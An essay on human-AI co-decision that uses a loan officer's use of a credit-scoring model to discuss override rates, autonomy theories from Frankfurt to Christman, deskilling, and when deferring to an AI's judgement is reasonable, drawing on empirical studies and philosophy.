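The largest synthesis of experiments on people working with AI is *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), in which Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision-making tasks, while creative tasks showed more promise. Combinations tended to outperform the better of the two when that was the person, and to do worse when it was the AI.

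The override arithmetic helps to explain that last result. When two judges of a yes-or-no question agree, they are both right or both wrong, so any difference in their accuracy must come from the cases in which they disagree. If the credit officer alone would get 850 loans right and the machine 900, the machine must be right in 50 more of their disagreements than she is. If she always overrode the machine when they disagreed, the total would fall to 850. She can improve on 900 only by accepting the machine's answer in most disagreements and overriding it in the right few, whereas an officer who is more accurate than the machine can beat it by always following her own judgment.

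In practice, people seem to defer to algorithms too rarely. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, cites a 2019 experiment in which participants changed their predictions after algorithmic advice in only 7 per cent of cases. In another experiment from the same year, people who received an algorithm's recommendations predicted more accurately than people who did not, but less accurately than the algorithm.

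### What an override rate reveals

The override rate is a very poor measure of how well people are using their judgement, though it tempts managers because overrides are easy to count. The officer who corrects 30 errors and the officer who corrects 60 both override 10 per cent of recommendations, but only the second improves the bank's lending. The bail judges are a real example, since the best and the worst overrode at similar rates.

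A change in the override rate can be just as uninformative. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain defendants. The judges returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

People may also agree with a machine to avoid the consequences of disagreeing. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in some bail cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases, which fits the idea that a recommendation changes how risky certain decisions are for the judge. Presumably a judge who follows a recommendation to release someone can point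 to it if the release goes wrong. A bank that punishes overrides will get fewer of them whatever its officers think, which is one reason to distrust the override rate as a management target.

A better measure accounts for whether the advice was right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that do this. It defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. An officer can do both in the same week, and her overall rate of agreement won't show it. In most of these experiments, people answer before they see the advice and again afterwards. The bank could do the same with a sample of files by having officers record a verdict before and after they see the score. It would then know when the score had changed an officer's mind, and it could compare both verdicts with what happened to the loans it made.

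One warning sign is that people accept wrong advice more often than right advice, because they would then do worse than if they overrode at random. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a study of college admissions, cites research by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations.

Even an accurately measured override rate misses some of what people do with a score. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to extreme ones. A mid-range score hardly indicates what to do, so ignoring it wouldn't count as an override, even though the caseworkers were plainly using their own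 judgement.

### Current models

All the field studies above concern fairly simple tests and risk scores, most of them in use before 2020. There is much less evidence about how professionals override today's language models. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) gave 134 industrial decision-makers either a conversational assistant built on a language model or a conventional dashboard for three tasks of increasing complexity. The assistant made the work feel less demanding and sped up the easier tasks, but these advantages shrank as the tasks became harder. Neither tool was consistently better for accuracy, and participants did not prefer to rely on the assistant alone for later decisions.

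The experiment measured how much people intended to rely on the tool and did not record overrides, so it can't show whether they would have rejected the right answers. Also, 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices, who may behave differently from a loan officer with ten years' experience.

The override arithmetic is also harder to apply to language models. If an assistant drafts a four-page assessment of the upholsterer's business, the officer can keep the cash-flow analysis, correct a date and rewrite the conclusion. She has neither accepted nor overridden the draft as a whole, and she and the assistant could both be wrong about the cash flow. Researchers would need to judge each change separately. The arithmetic still applies to the final decision, and it implies that as models become more accurate, fewer officers will be able to improve on them by overriding.

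### A small right to adjust

Letting people adjust an algorithm's output, even slightly, can reduce algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice after seeing it make mistakes, even when it outperforms the alternative. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked participants to forecast students' scores on a standardised test, paid them for accuracy, and let them choose whether to use an imperfect statistical model. Participants were considerably more likely to choose the model if they could adjust its forecasts, and they forecast better as a result. The size of the permitted adjustment made little difference, even when the limit was as low as two percentiles. People who could adjust the model were also more satisfied with the process. De-Arteaga and colleagues, citing this work, describe users as knowingly giving up some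 accuracy to gain control.

The right to adjust the bank's scores slightly can change very few decisions. Suppose the machine scores 1,000 applicants from 1 to 100, with ten people on each score, and recommends approval at 60 or above. If the officer may move any score by up to two points, she can reverse the result only for the 40 applicants who score 58, 59, 60 or 61. The machine's recommendations are also least certain in these cases. If 55 per cent of them are right, reversing all 40 would lose 22 correct decisions and gain 18. Although she could adjust every applicant's score, the net loss would be only four correct decisions in 1,000.

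She may be satisfied even if she changes few results, because she can record what she noticed in each file and the final score is partly her work. The experiments suggest that people want some control over a forecast but care much less about getting more.

So a small right to adjust can improve decisions, mainly because it makes people more willing to use a model that performs better than they do. It does much less to give the officer what she is owed. If the upholsterer scores 35, she can raise his score to 37 but must still refuse him. Dietvorst and his colleagues did not deceive their participants, who knew the limits, but a bank could easily offer its staff this kind of adjustment in place of real latitude and then point to how contented they are.

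### Latitude that makes decisions worse

Suppose the bank discovers that the machine was wrong in only 30 of every 100 cases where its officer overrode it. The bank then has a reason to stop her, because her overrides make its decisions less accurate. She might reply that people are entitled to govern their own decisions, including the bad ones. The upholsterer could make that argument fairly strongly if a model predicted that he would regret buying the van, because the van and the debt would be his. The argument is weaker for the officer because her mistakes affect applicants and the bank.

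A bank employee who wants the power to overturn a machine's recommendations might argue that it would make her job less stressful, since people with little control over their work tend to suffer more strain when demands are heavy. The bank could address this by letting her choose her methods and schedule, without having to let her overturn recommendations.

A more practical reply is that the bank may be wrong about her. If her overrides were no better than a coin toss, then over 100 overrides, luck alone would typically move her tally of correct ones by about five, so the bank may not be able to tell from a year's figures whether she is slightly helpful or slightly harmful. Angelova and colleagues could estimate what share of judges beat the algorithm, but their estimates were generally too imprecise to identify which judges did. A bank that withdrew the power from everyone would lose the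 good overrides along with the bad. This reply supports letting officers keep some latitude while the bank gathers evidence, but only because latitude might improve decisions.

Her best argument for being allowed to override the machine is that she has to sign the decision. Whatever her record, she can object to signing a refusal that she believes is wrong and cannot change. The bank can meet that objection by letting her override the machine, or by recording the decision as the machine's and removing her name.

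## Reflexivity: autonomy as judging one's own reasons

A credit officer with plenty of time and a working override button may still refuse the upholsterer for a reason she would be ashamed of, such as wanting to get home early. Procedural theories of autonomy address this problem by holding that a decision is a person's own if she stands in the right relation to the motives behind it. Many of these theories put no limit on what the motives may be. Reath (1998), in *Autonomy, ethical*, describes this approach as allowing any values that the person accepts on her own. The theories disagree about what it means to accept a motive on one's own.

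### Frankfurt's three addicts

Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, distinguished desires by what they are about. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as sign a refusal. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, a first-order desire. A person's will is the first-order desire that moves her to act, and she has a second-order volition when she wants a certain desire to be her will. For example, a doctor who treats addicts might want to feel their craving in order to understand them, without wanting it to make him take the drug. He has a second-order desire for the craving but no second-order volition in favour of it.

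Frankfurt imagined three addicts with equally irresistible cravings. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and always loses his struggle against it. He can sensibly say that a force other than his own makes him take the drug. The wanton addict doesn't care which of his desires moves him. He may reason carefully about how to get the drug, but he never asks whether he wants to want it. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would revive it if it faded. His will isn't free, because the craving would move him whatever he thought of it. But Frankfurt held that he takes the drug "freely and of his own free will", because he has made the desire his own.

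Suppose three loan officers sign refusals mainly to clear the queue. The first wants the evidence in the files to motivate her instead, and is dismayed that it doesn't. The second thinks a lot about how to work faster but never considers what motivates her. The third thinks the bank pays her for speed and is glad that speed drives her. All three could have identical records and the same freedom to decide cases, but only the third has the will she wants. The comparison with addiction is imperfect, because the first officer could presumably slow down if she accepted the consequences. Frankfurt did not require second-order volitions to be wise or moral, so the third officer passes his test even if she is wrong about what the bank pays her for.

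### Dworkin and Christman

In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), Gerald Dworkin defined autonomy as a capacity to reflect critically on one's first-order preferences and desires, and to accept them or try to change them in light of higher-order preferences and values. He came to think that harmony between desires was not enough for autonomy, since the dismayed officer could achieve it by lowering her standards until she no longer minded. On his view, her autonomy depends on whether she can ask if she should go on signing for the sake of speed, and can act on her answer.

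Under Dworkin's definition, people can autonomously limit their own freedom. His example was Odysseus, who ordered his crew to tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. An officer who asks the bank to hide the machine's score until she has written down her own verdict does something similar.

John Christman added a person's history to the conditions for autonomy. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) explain in *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility* that he requires her to be able to form effective intentions from her values and reflect critically on them. He also requires that she would not feel alienated from those values if she reflected on them at length, under a range of conditions, and considered how she came to hold them. She is alienated from a value if she could not fit it into an acceptable story of who she has been over time. She does not have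 to actually carry out this longer reflection.

Suppose the credit officer has come to distrust irregular income, then learns that she picked up this opinion by watching the machine reject self-employed people for a year. If she thinks, "I would never have accepted that as a reason," the opinion fails Christman's test. But if she concludes that she learned something true about lending, the opinion could be authentically hers even though it came from software.

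### What makes the endorsement hers?

Hierarchical theories face a regress. If the officer's wish to clear the queue is hers because she wants it to move her, something must make that second-order volition hers too. If a third-order desire does so, a fourth must make the third hers, and so on. But if the second-order volition can be hers without a higher-order desire, it isn't clear why the first-order desire needed one.

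Frankfurt's first reply was that a decisive commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves no further question. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that this is only an arbitrary refusal to consider higher orders. Peeters recounts in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* that Frankfurt later conceded that his idea of decisive commitment was "terribly obscure". Frankfurt turned to satisfaction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* explains as an absence of "restlessness or resistance" towards one's motives. This is a better reply, because an absence of resistance isn't another desire that needs endorsing. But an officer on her ninetieth file of the day may feel no resistance because she is exhausted. Frankfurt can exclude her case only by requiring that satisfaction come from some understanding of one's own state of mind, and he then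 has to explain why that understanding has authority.

*Disputing Autonomy* (2008) contrasts structural replies like Frankfurt's with the procedural replies of Dworkin, Christman and Alfred Mele. In the procedural replies, an endorsement gets its authority from how the person reached it, much as we trust a sum because of the method used, so the chain of endorsements ends in a process rather than a higher desire. This seems the more useful reply for co-decisions because parts of the process can be inspected. The bank can find out whether the officer had time to think, knew how the model worked, and was free to decide against it.

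### When somebody else arranges the endorsement

Suppose the bank's software supplier runs a training course that leaves officers adoring the model and feeling disloyal whenever they doubt it. The credit officer now wholeheartedly wants the model's scores to move her. A strict version of Frankfurt's theory counts her as autonomous because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) points out, such theories disregard where a person's higher-order attitudes came from.

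Frankfurt was prepared to accept a similar case. He wrote that if somebody deliberately turned a man into a willing addict, both might be fully responsible for the man's taking the drug, just as two people who flick separate switches at the same moment are each fully responsible for the light going on. Frankfurt may be right about responsibility, but that doesn't settle whether the man governs himself.

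The historical reply is better. Christman and Mele hold that a self-governing person can evaluate her motives against her other beliefs and desires, and adjust them. If the course took away the officer's ability to question the model, the supplier governs her reliance on it. But all training changes people, so a theory must explain which influences distort reflection. One answer is that distorting influences make people less responsive to reasons. If evidence that self-employed borrowers repay as reliably as others would change the officer's mind, the course may simply have persuaded her, but if nothing would change it, the course has distorted her reflection. The drawback of this answer is that the theory now depends on what counts as a good reason, and no longer only on the officer's own psychology.

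Reflection may also fail to expose values that people adopted because they had no better option. Rubel and colleagues describe an employee who decides that management jobs are unattractive after the boss keeps promoting others. Similarly, an officer whose supervisor reverses all her overrides may come to regard overriding as showing off, and may still think so after careful reflection. Rubel and colleagues therefore combine psychological conditions for autonomy with social ones. Andrea Westlund objects to inward-looking theories for a different reason. She argues that a self-governing person must also be ready to answer to others.

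### Feeling autonomous

Psychologists often use "autonomy" for something close to reflective endorsement but easier to measure. In Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory, autonomy is one of three basic psychological needs, along with competence and relatedness. A person satisfies it when she experiences her actions as willing and self-endorsed. The opposite is feeling controlled by other people or her own guilt.

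The theory ranks motives by how fully a person has made them her own. A loan officer might read files carefully because her supervisor checks, because she would feel guilty otherwise, because she thinks careful lending matters, or because that belief fits with everything else she cares about. Only the last two motives count as fairly autonomous. She needs none of these motives for work she enjoys for its own sake.

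Autonomy in this sense differs from independence, which means not relying on others. An officer who gladly uses the machine depends on it but is still autonomous. If her bank made her work without it against her wishes, she would be independent but controlled. Valery Chirkov and colleagues tested the distinction in 2003 with students in South Korea, Russia, Turkey and the United States. In all four countries, students who followed cultural practices for reasons they had more fully made their own reported greater well-being, whether the practices were individualist or collectivist.

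A bank that wants motivated staff may be right to measure felt endorsement. But felt endorsement is a poor test of whether staff govern their own decisions, because the supplier's training course would raise their scores. The dismayed officer would score badly even though she sees her situation more accurately than her colleagues do. According to procedural theories, autonomy depends on how people would respond if they learned how they came to feel as they do, and a questionnaire about their feelings cannot establish that.

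### Questioning the arrangements

In sociology and management research, reflexivity covers the circumstances in which a person decides as well as her motives. Donald Schön argued in *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983) that professionals usually know what to do without being able to say how they know it. When something surprises them, they may start to think about what they are doing while they do it, which Schön called reflection-in-action. They may also change their minds about what the problem is. A banker who began by asking whether the upholsterer could afford the loan might realise that the problem is the repayment dates, which don't match the months when the upholsterer's customers pay.

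The sociologist Margaret Archer defined reflexivity as the ordinary mental ability to consider oneself in relation to one's social context, and vice versa. People exercise it in what she called the internal conversation. She concluded from interviews that they do so in different ways. Some need to talk a plan over with others before they trust it, while others go straight from private deliberation to action. Some keep criticising their own deliberations, and some find that thinking about their situation only makes them more distressed. A bank that has each officer work alone at a screen may therefore hinder those who think best with others, even if it gives them plenty of time.

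In 2004, the management scholar Ann Cunliffe argued for critically reflexive practice, in which managers question the assumptions behind their actions, how those actions affect others, and what counts as good management. An officer who follows Frankfurt might ask whether she wants the score to move her. Following Cunliffe, she would also ask why the bank predicts missed payments rather than, say, how many businesses its loans keep open, and whose interests that choice serves.

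Christman's theory already requires a person to question some of what shaped her decision, though it would be too demanding to say she governs the decision only if she has questioned all of it. If the officer wants to know how she came to distrust irregular income, she will have to look at what the bank's model predicts and which applicants she learned to notice from it.

### Endorsing the advice and endorsing the reliance

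In a co-decision, the officer can endorse a particular recommendation or a policy of relying on the machine. She endorses the recommendation to refuse the upholsterer if she accepts the reasons for refusal as her own, or would on reflection. Her policy, which she may never have put into words, covers which recommendations she accepts without checking, which she checks, and what would make her stop trusting the machine.

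She can endorse the policy of relying on the model without endorsing every recommendation. Suppose she tests the model on 200 old files, finds it reliable for people with salaries, and now accepts its recommendations for them at a glance. When it recommends refusing a teacher, she couldn't say what was wrong with his application, but she could explain why she relied on the model.

The opposite is also possible, and I think more troubling. Suppose every refusal comes with a plausible printed reason, and the officer considers and accepts each one. At the end of the year, she discovers that she has refused all 60 of her self-employed applicants, which she would never have accepted as a policy. Thinking harder about each file might not have helped, because each refusal looked reasonable and the problem was visible only in the total. To judge her policy, she needs different information, such as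 how often she agrees with the machine about different kinds of applicant and how the resulting loans turn out.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Bratman holds that a person's longer-term plans help to constitute her point of view. Endorsing a policy is closer to this view than to Frankfurt's, since it doesn't consist in forming a higher-order desire. An officer with four minutes per file can't examine every reason, so much of her autonomy may depend on whether she would endorse her policy and can revise it.

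### How advice can weaken the judgement that should check it

The account by Buijsman and colleagues gives good reasons to worry about the policy, although it doesn't distinguish these two kinds of endorsement. It begins with Martin Heidegger's observation that people stop noticing a tool while it works. A carpenter attends to the nail until the hammer breaks, then to the hammer. Using a tool skilfully involves switching attention between the task and the tool at the right moments. Machine advice seldom prompts the switch, because it lacks the warning signs of a broken tool.

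Users know in general terms how AI systems fail. The systems do poorly on unfamiliar inputs and pick up patterns that don't hold elsewhere, as when image recognition software mistakes other bright yellow objects for bananas. But a user usually can't see which pattern produced a given output. Confidence ratings are only a partial remedy, since small changes to an input can produce wildly wrong answers with high confidence (the research cited for this is from 2019 and 2020, so newer systems may do better). In the tests that Buijsman and colleagues cite, popular explanation techniques did not help people reject more wrong outputs or accept more right ones. The credit officer is left with a general claim about the model, such as that it is right nine times in ten, which doesn't help much in deciding whether it is right about the upholsterer.

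One might object that this is ignorance, not a loss of autonomy. A traveller with a misprinted timetable misses her train but still governs her journey. Buijsman and colleagues answer that a person uses metacognition, the monitoring of her own thinking, to track whether her actions serve the values and aims she endorses. She can't do this if work feels fluent whether or not it is going well. I find this answer more convincing for policies than for single decisions. After one undetected error, the officer is much like the traveller. But if she can never find out which recommendations were errors, she has no sound basis for revising her reliance on the machine, and Dworkin's capacity to revise is of little use to her.

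Long reliance may then weaken the skill she would need to catch errors herself. Buijsman and colleagues cite the finance professionals who reported knowing less about their customers, as well as a review by Sutton and colleagues covering other occupations. Doctors became less confident in their own diagnoses after relying on decision support, and auditors who had mostly worked with support software performed audit tasks worse than others with similar experience. People may also never acquire the skills. In a study by Darvishi and colleagues, students gave good feedback on each other's work while an AI tool prompted them, but shorter and more generic feedback once the prompts stopped. Buijsman and colleagues acknowledge that this study did not follow the students for long, so it is better evidence of dependence than of lost skill.

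They distinguish cognitive deskilling, in which people lose the knowledge they need for sound judgement, from metacognitive deskilling, in which they lose confidence in their unaided judgement. An officer might still recognise a healthy order book but no longer trust herself to act on it. The two could reinforce each other, since someone who knows less and doubts herself more will rely on the machine more and get less practice. The evidence so far supports only parts of this loop. Losing confidence can also be an improvement if the officer used to overrate herself.

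The last part of the argument concerns values. The experiments with biased writing and image-classification assistants showed that people can take on a machine's bias, and in the image experiment, participants who trusted the assistant more made more errors. Citing Kidd and Birhane, Buijsman and colleagues explain that people consult a machine when they are uncertain and open to learning, and that what they learn then can be hard to dislodge. They postulate that small shifts could build up over repeated use until a professional holds values that conflict with her deepest commitments, without noticing that they changed.

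They regard this as worse than losing competence, which may return when the system is removed and whose loss is easier to notice. Somebody whose values have shifted may use the new values to judge whether anything is wrong, and even if she notices the shift, she has to choose between two inconsistent sets of values that both feel like hers. This also complicates Christman's test, because the officer's reflection on her distrust of irregular income may already be tainted by that distrust. She would have a better chance of judging it fairly if she could reread notes on self-employed applicants from before the model arrived. Buijsman and colleagues suggest remedies including warnings about unusual cases, regular practice without the machine, and deliberate pauses for reflection.

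### Reflecting without power

Suppose the credit officer reads the upholsterer's file carefully, examines her prejudices, and enters an approval. She does not know that the software sends a refusal whatever she enters. Frankfurt discussed a person who has lost freedom of action without realising it, and concluded that her will might remain as free as before. By his standard, the officer's will may also be free.

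Frankfurt's theory doesn't require us to conclude that the officer governed the decision. That would be a strange conclusion, since she decided to approve the upholsterer's loan and it was refused. Frankfurt said that someone with both freedom of action and freedom of the will has all the freedom it is possible to want, which implies that a person can have one without the other. Rubel and colleagues use Joel Feinberg's distinction between the capacity for self-government and its successful exercise. Like a hostage, the officer keeps the capacity but can't exercise it over what matters to her.

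The case is harder if she wants to refuse the upholsterer anyway. Suppose the software accepts only refusals, and she signs one because she thinks he can't afford the van. She is rather like the willing addict. She could not have approved the loan, but she acted on a motive she endorses, so Frankfurt would say she refused him of her own free will. That seems right about this refusal, but it doesn't give the bank a reason to keep blocking approvals, because she will need to be able to approve a loan the next time she disagrees with the software.

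### Deciding well by habit

A loan officer with twenty years' experience might approve a baker's loan in two minutes without thinking about her own motives. A theory that required her to examine them would over-intellectualise autonomy. It would count most ordinary decisions as less than autonomous and favour people who are good at talking about themselves.

Frankfurt did not require explicit reflection every time. He allowed that a person's will may conform to her higher-order volitions in a way that is "thoughtless and spontaneous", as when someone who wants to be kind is simply kind. Under Christman's hypothetical test, the officer's habit is also her own if she would stand by it after reflecting on it, even if she never does reflect on it.

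Another officer might agree with the machine in two minutes, also by habit. The bank could tell the two apart by putting a duplicated invoice in the baker's file. If the experienced officer stops and the other signs, only the experienced officer's habit gives way to reflection when something is wrong. Schön's account of surprise fits her well. If long use of the machine makes her worse at spotting duplicated invoices, she could lose this sensitivity without her work feeling any different.

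This reply works less well when reflection misleads someone. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he ought to turn him in. Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder used the case to argue that a person's considered judgement may represent her less well than the motives she acts on. Similarly, an officer might believe that scores are objective and hunches are prejudice, approve the upholsterer anyway because his order book impresses her, and then reproach herself for being weak. If her autonomy depends on her reflective verdict, her best judgement that day counts against her autonomy. Christman could say that sustained reflection would show her where her contempt for hunches came from. Perhaps it would, but some people could reflect for years and still trust the score over their hunches.

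Relying on dispositions is also a problem because a person can have a disposition without being able to exercise it. A glass wrapped in thick packing is still fragile, though it won't break when somebody drops it. Similarly, an officer who gets a new file every ninety seconds may still be disposed to reflect, though she never has time to do it. It seems wrong to call her autonomous because of what she would do in a different job. A defender of reflexivity should therefore require that she can exercise the disposition in the job she has, which means she needs enough decision latitude to stop when something in a file bothers her.

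## Whether following a better judge gives up autonomy

The officer who tested the model on 200 old files now defers to its recommendations for people with salaries. She hasn't worked out for herself whether the teacher would repay, but she has good evidence that the model judges such cases better than she does. The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff would have said that she has stopped governing her decisions, which seems harsh given that evidence. Joseph Raz thought that a person's own reasons could require following a better judge.

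### Wolff's argument

In *The Conflict Between Authority and Autonomy*, a chapter of *In Defense of Anarchism*, Wolff (1970) starts from the premise that people are responsible for their actions because they can choose and reason about their choices. He infers that they are obliged to take responsibility, which means trying to find out what they ought to do by gathering knowledge, examining their motives, predicting outcomes and criticising principles. He defines autonomy as taking full responsibility in this way.

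His other main premise concerns authority, which he defines as a right to be obeyed. To obey someone is to do what he says because he says it. Wolff thinks an autonomous person can do what someone else tells him to do, but not because he was told to. So nobody can obey an authority and act autonomously at the same time. Since Wolff also holds that autonomy is our primary obligation, he concludes that anarchism is the only political doctrine consistent with autonomy.

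Wolff's examples allow more deference than his conclusion suggests. A passenger on a sinking ship may follow the captain's orders because disobedience would cause confusion. She isn't obeying the captain in Wolff's sense, because she would follow another passenger for the same reason if everyone else were doing so. A patient who commits himself to whatever his doctor prescribes forfeits his autonomy over his health, but Wolff thought this could be reasonable. He even wondered whether refusing to forfeit autonomy is ever reasonable in a world of technical expertise. The patient remains responsible for what he does on the doctor's orders.

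Wolff was writing about commands, whereas a credit score is a forecast. Philosophers distinguish practical authorities, which give reasons for action, from theoretical authorities, which give reasons for belief. *Theoretical Anarchism* (2014) argues that we should accept or reject anarchism about both, unless someone can find a relevant difference between them. Wolff seems to have assumed there is one. He wrote that a responsible person can learn about his moral obligations only as a mathematician learns from other mathematicians, by hearing an argument and recognising that it is valid, and not as one learns from an explorer, by believing reports of things one cannot see.

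This restriction applies to obligations but not to matters of fact, such as geography. The officer could therefore accept the machine's estimate that the upholsterer has a 20 per cent chance of defaulting. She would forfeit her autonomy if she also accepted on trust its conclusion that she ought to refuse him, because that depends on what a default would cost and who would bear that cost.

### Raz's reply

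Raz accepted that people should act on their own reasons, but denied that they always do so best by consulting those reasons directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) sets out the three parts of his service conception of authority. According to the normal justification thesis, a person normally has authority over someone who would comply better with the reasons that already apply to her by following that person's directives than by trying to follow those reasons herself. The dependence thesis requires the authority to base its directives on those same reasons. The pre-emption thesis is the most controversial, because it implies that a directive replaces the reasons it was based on, so the subject doesn't weigh it alongside them.

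Pre-emption has a limited scope. A manager's instruction can exclude an employee's view that another task would be more efficient without excluding the fact that the assigned task is dangerous. Authority also extends only to the people and subjects for which following it brings an improvement. The model might have something like authority over a newly hired officer but not over a colleague with twenty years' experience, or over both officers when the applicant is salaried but not when the applicant is self-employed.

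The dependence thesis also requires a model's advice to reflect the officer's own reasons, which accuracy alone doesn't guarantee. A model that predicts missed payments takes account of one of those reasons. If the bank had instead trained it to favour applicants who would also buy insurance, following it would serve reasons that may not be hers, even if it predicted insurance sales well.

Raz also accepted that deciding for oneself sometimes matters more than deciding well. A friend might choose a better present for your mother than you would, but it could still be more important that you choose it. This independence condition protects the upholsterer's choice of trade better than the loan officer's choice of borrowers, because people don't apply for loans so that the officer can experience deciding.

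### Why weighing everything again can lower accuracy

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, explains the track-record argument for deferring to a machine. If a source reliably outperforms you, mixing your own view back in risks making you less accurate. This counts against treating the machine's answer as one piece of evidence and then reconsidering the whole file, even though that seems more thoughtful.

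One way this happens is double counting. Suppose one sole trader in 20 defaults, and a high card balance is twice as common among those who default as among those who don't. A florist has a high balance, so the machine puts her chance of default at about 9.5 per cent, just under the 10 per cent at which the bank stops lending. The officer, trying to be diligent, opens the file, notices the balance and doubles the odds again, even though the score already includes it. She arrives at 17 per cent and refuses a loan the bank should have made.

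Noise in the officer's own judgement can also do harm. Suppose the machine's estimates of default risk typically miss by 5 percentage points and hers by 10, and neither tends to be too high or too low. She could take a weighted average of the two.

| Weight on the officer's estimate | Typical error if their mistakes are independent | Typical error if their mistakes are correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
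| None | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 20 per cent | 4.5 | 5.3 |
| 40 per cent | 5.0 | 6.1 |
| 50 per cent | 5.6 | 6.6 |

The track-record argument therefore does not always hold. A worse judge can improve on a better judge's estimate by combining it with her own, if her mistakes are independent and she gives her estimate a small enough weight. But the most she can gain here is half a point, and weighting the two estimates equally is less accurate than using the machine's alone. When the officer and the machine make similar mistakes, which is likely if they are reading the same file, giving her estimate any weight reduces accuracy. An officer who doesn't know how far her mistakes overlap with the machine's may do best to leave her estimate out.

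### When she knows something the machine does not

The upholsterer has a signed contract to re-cover a hotel's furniture over the next two years, but the model has no field for contracts. It puts his chance of default at 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4. If such contracts are three times as common among applicants with his score who repay as among those who default, his odds of default fall to 1 to 12, or just under 8 per cent, and the officer should lend to him. The comparison has to be among applicants with his score because the model may already have captured some of the same information from his bank deposits.

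Lange thinks a user should withhold or reconsider deference if the user has evidence the machine lacked, if the question lies outside the domain in which the system was validated, if there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, or if a comparably reliable person or machine disagrees. He presents this as a "total evidence" view, on which AI outputs contribute to a user's reasons without replacing them. He prefers it to pre-emption partly because people may assume that a successful system has already considered whatever they know. But if none of the four conditions holds, the user simply defers. This makes his view much closer to Raz's than the label suggests, since Raz never thought that a directive excludes reasons outside its scope.

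Critics of Raz object that a person can't know whether a case is an exception without doing the very deliberation that pre-emption is supposed to spare her. He answered that she should depart only from clear mistakes, and that a clear mistake need not be a big one. If someone adds up thirty numbers, exactly one of which contains a fraction, and gets a whole number, you can tell that the total is wrong without redoing the sum. Similarly, if the summary gives a business with four employees a turnover of zero, the officer can see that something is wrong. The hotel contract is harder because she has to judge how much it matters, but she can do that without reconsidering the rest of the file.

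### Moral questions

The machine's recommendation to refuse combines a forecast with a judgment about what risk the bank should take. Some of the officer's questions are more clearly moral, such as whether it is fair to hold a man's postcode against him if it does predict default. She could ask a chatbot, but many people who would happily let a machine forecast repayments would find it odd to adopt its answer about fairness just because the machine gave it.

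Sarah McGrath's *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference* (2009) examines this oddness in the case of someone who has all the relevant facts and still takes another person's word for what is right. If moral questions have correct answers, some people are presumably better at finding them, so it isn't obvious why relying on those people is stranger than relying on a good doctor.

Alison Hills argues in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) that the problem with deferring to someone else's moral judgment is that the person who defers doesn't gain moral understanding. Her example is Eleanor, who accepts that eating meat is wrong because a trustworthy friend tells her so. Eleanor may now know that it is wrong, but she doesn't understand why. She couldn't explain it in her own words or work out whether using leather is wrong too. Hills thinks that we have strong reasons to seek such understanding,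 and that acting well in the fullest sense means acting for the reasons that make the action right. An officer who stopped using postcodes only because a chatbot advised it might be doing the right thing, but couldn't say whether the same objection applies to first names.

David Enoch replied in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014) with an argument about risk. He considers a man who tends to support his country's wars at first and regret it later, and whose friend has a better record. Enoch argues that when the next war approaches, the man should defer to his friend. If he insists on his own judgement, he exposes other people to a greater risk of being wronged for the sake of his own understanding. Enoch can grant Hills that a person who needs to defer is missing something, but he thinks making up for it doesn't justify wronging somebody.

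Enoch's argument seems the stronger one for an officer whose moral errors fall on applicants, but it depends on the premise that her adviser's judgement is better than hers, which is hard to establish for a machine. The man in Enoch's example knows his friend's record because he later came to agree with him. A bank can check forecasts of default against the loans it made, but it has no comparable record of a chatbot's past answers about fairness. The officer can't show that the chatbot's judgement is better than hers by grading those answers against her own opinions. She does better to ask it for an argument and see whether the argument persuades her, as Wolff's mathematician does with his colleagues.

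### Authority or instrument

A cook checking whether the oven is hot enough reads the thermometer and doesn't average the reading with her own impression. This looks like pre-emption, yet few people would call a thermometer an authority. The scoring model could be the same kind of instrument on a larger scale.

Lange argues that some AI systems qualify as artificial epistemic authorities, which do for their users what human experts do for laypeople. In his view, authority over belief depends on being reliably better placed to know and doesn't require having beliefs or intending to communicate. He adds that few current systems easily meet the standard, which includes sustained accuracy, continuing checks and some means for users to detect failures. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that high accuracy is enough for authority and that AI systems can have genuine epistemic expertise. In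 *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, Mizrahi (2025) argues that large language models cannot be epistemic authorities because they cannot take responsibility or be held accountable.

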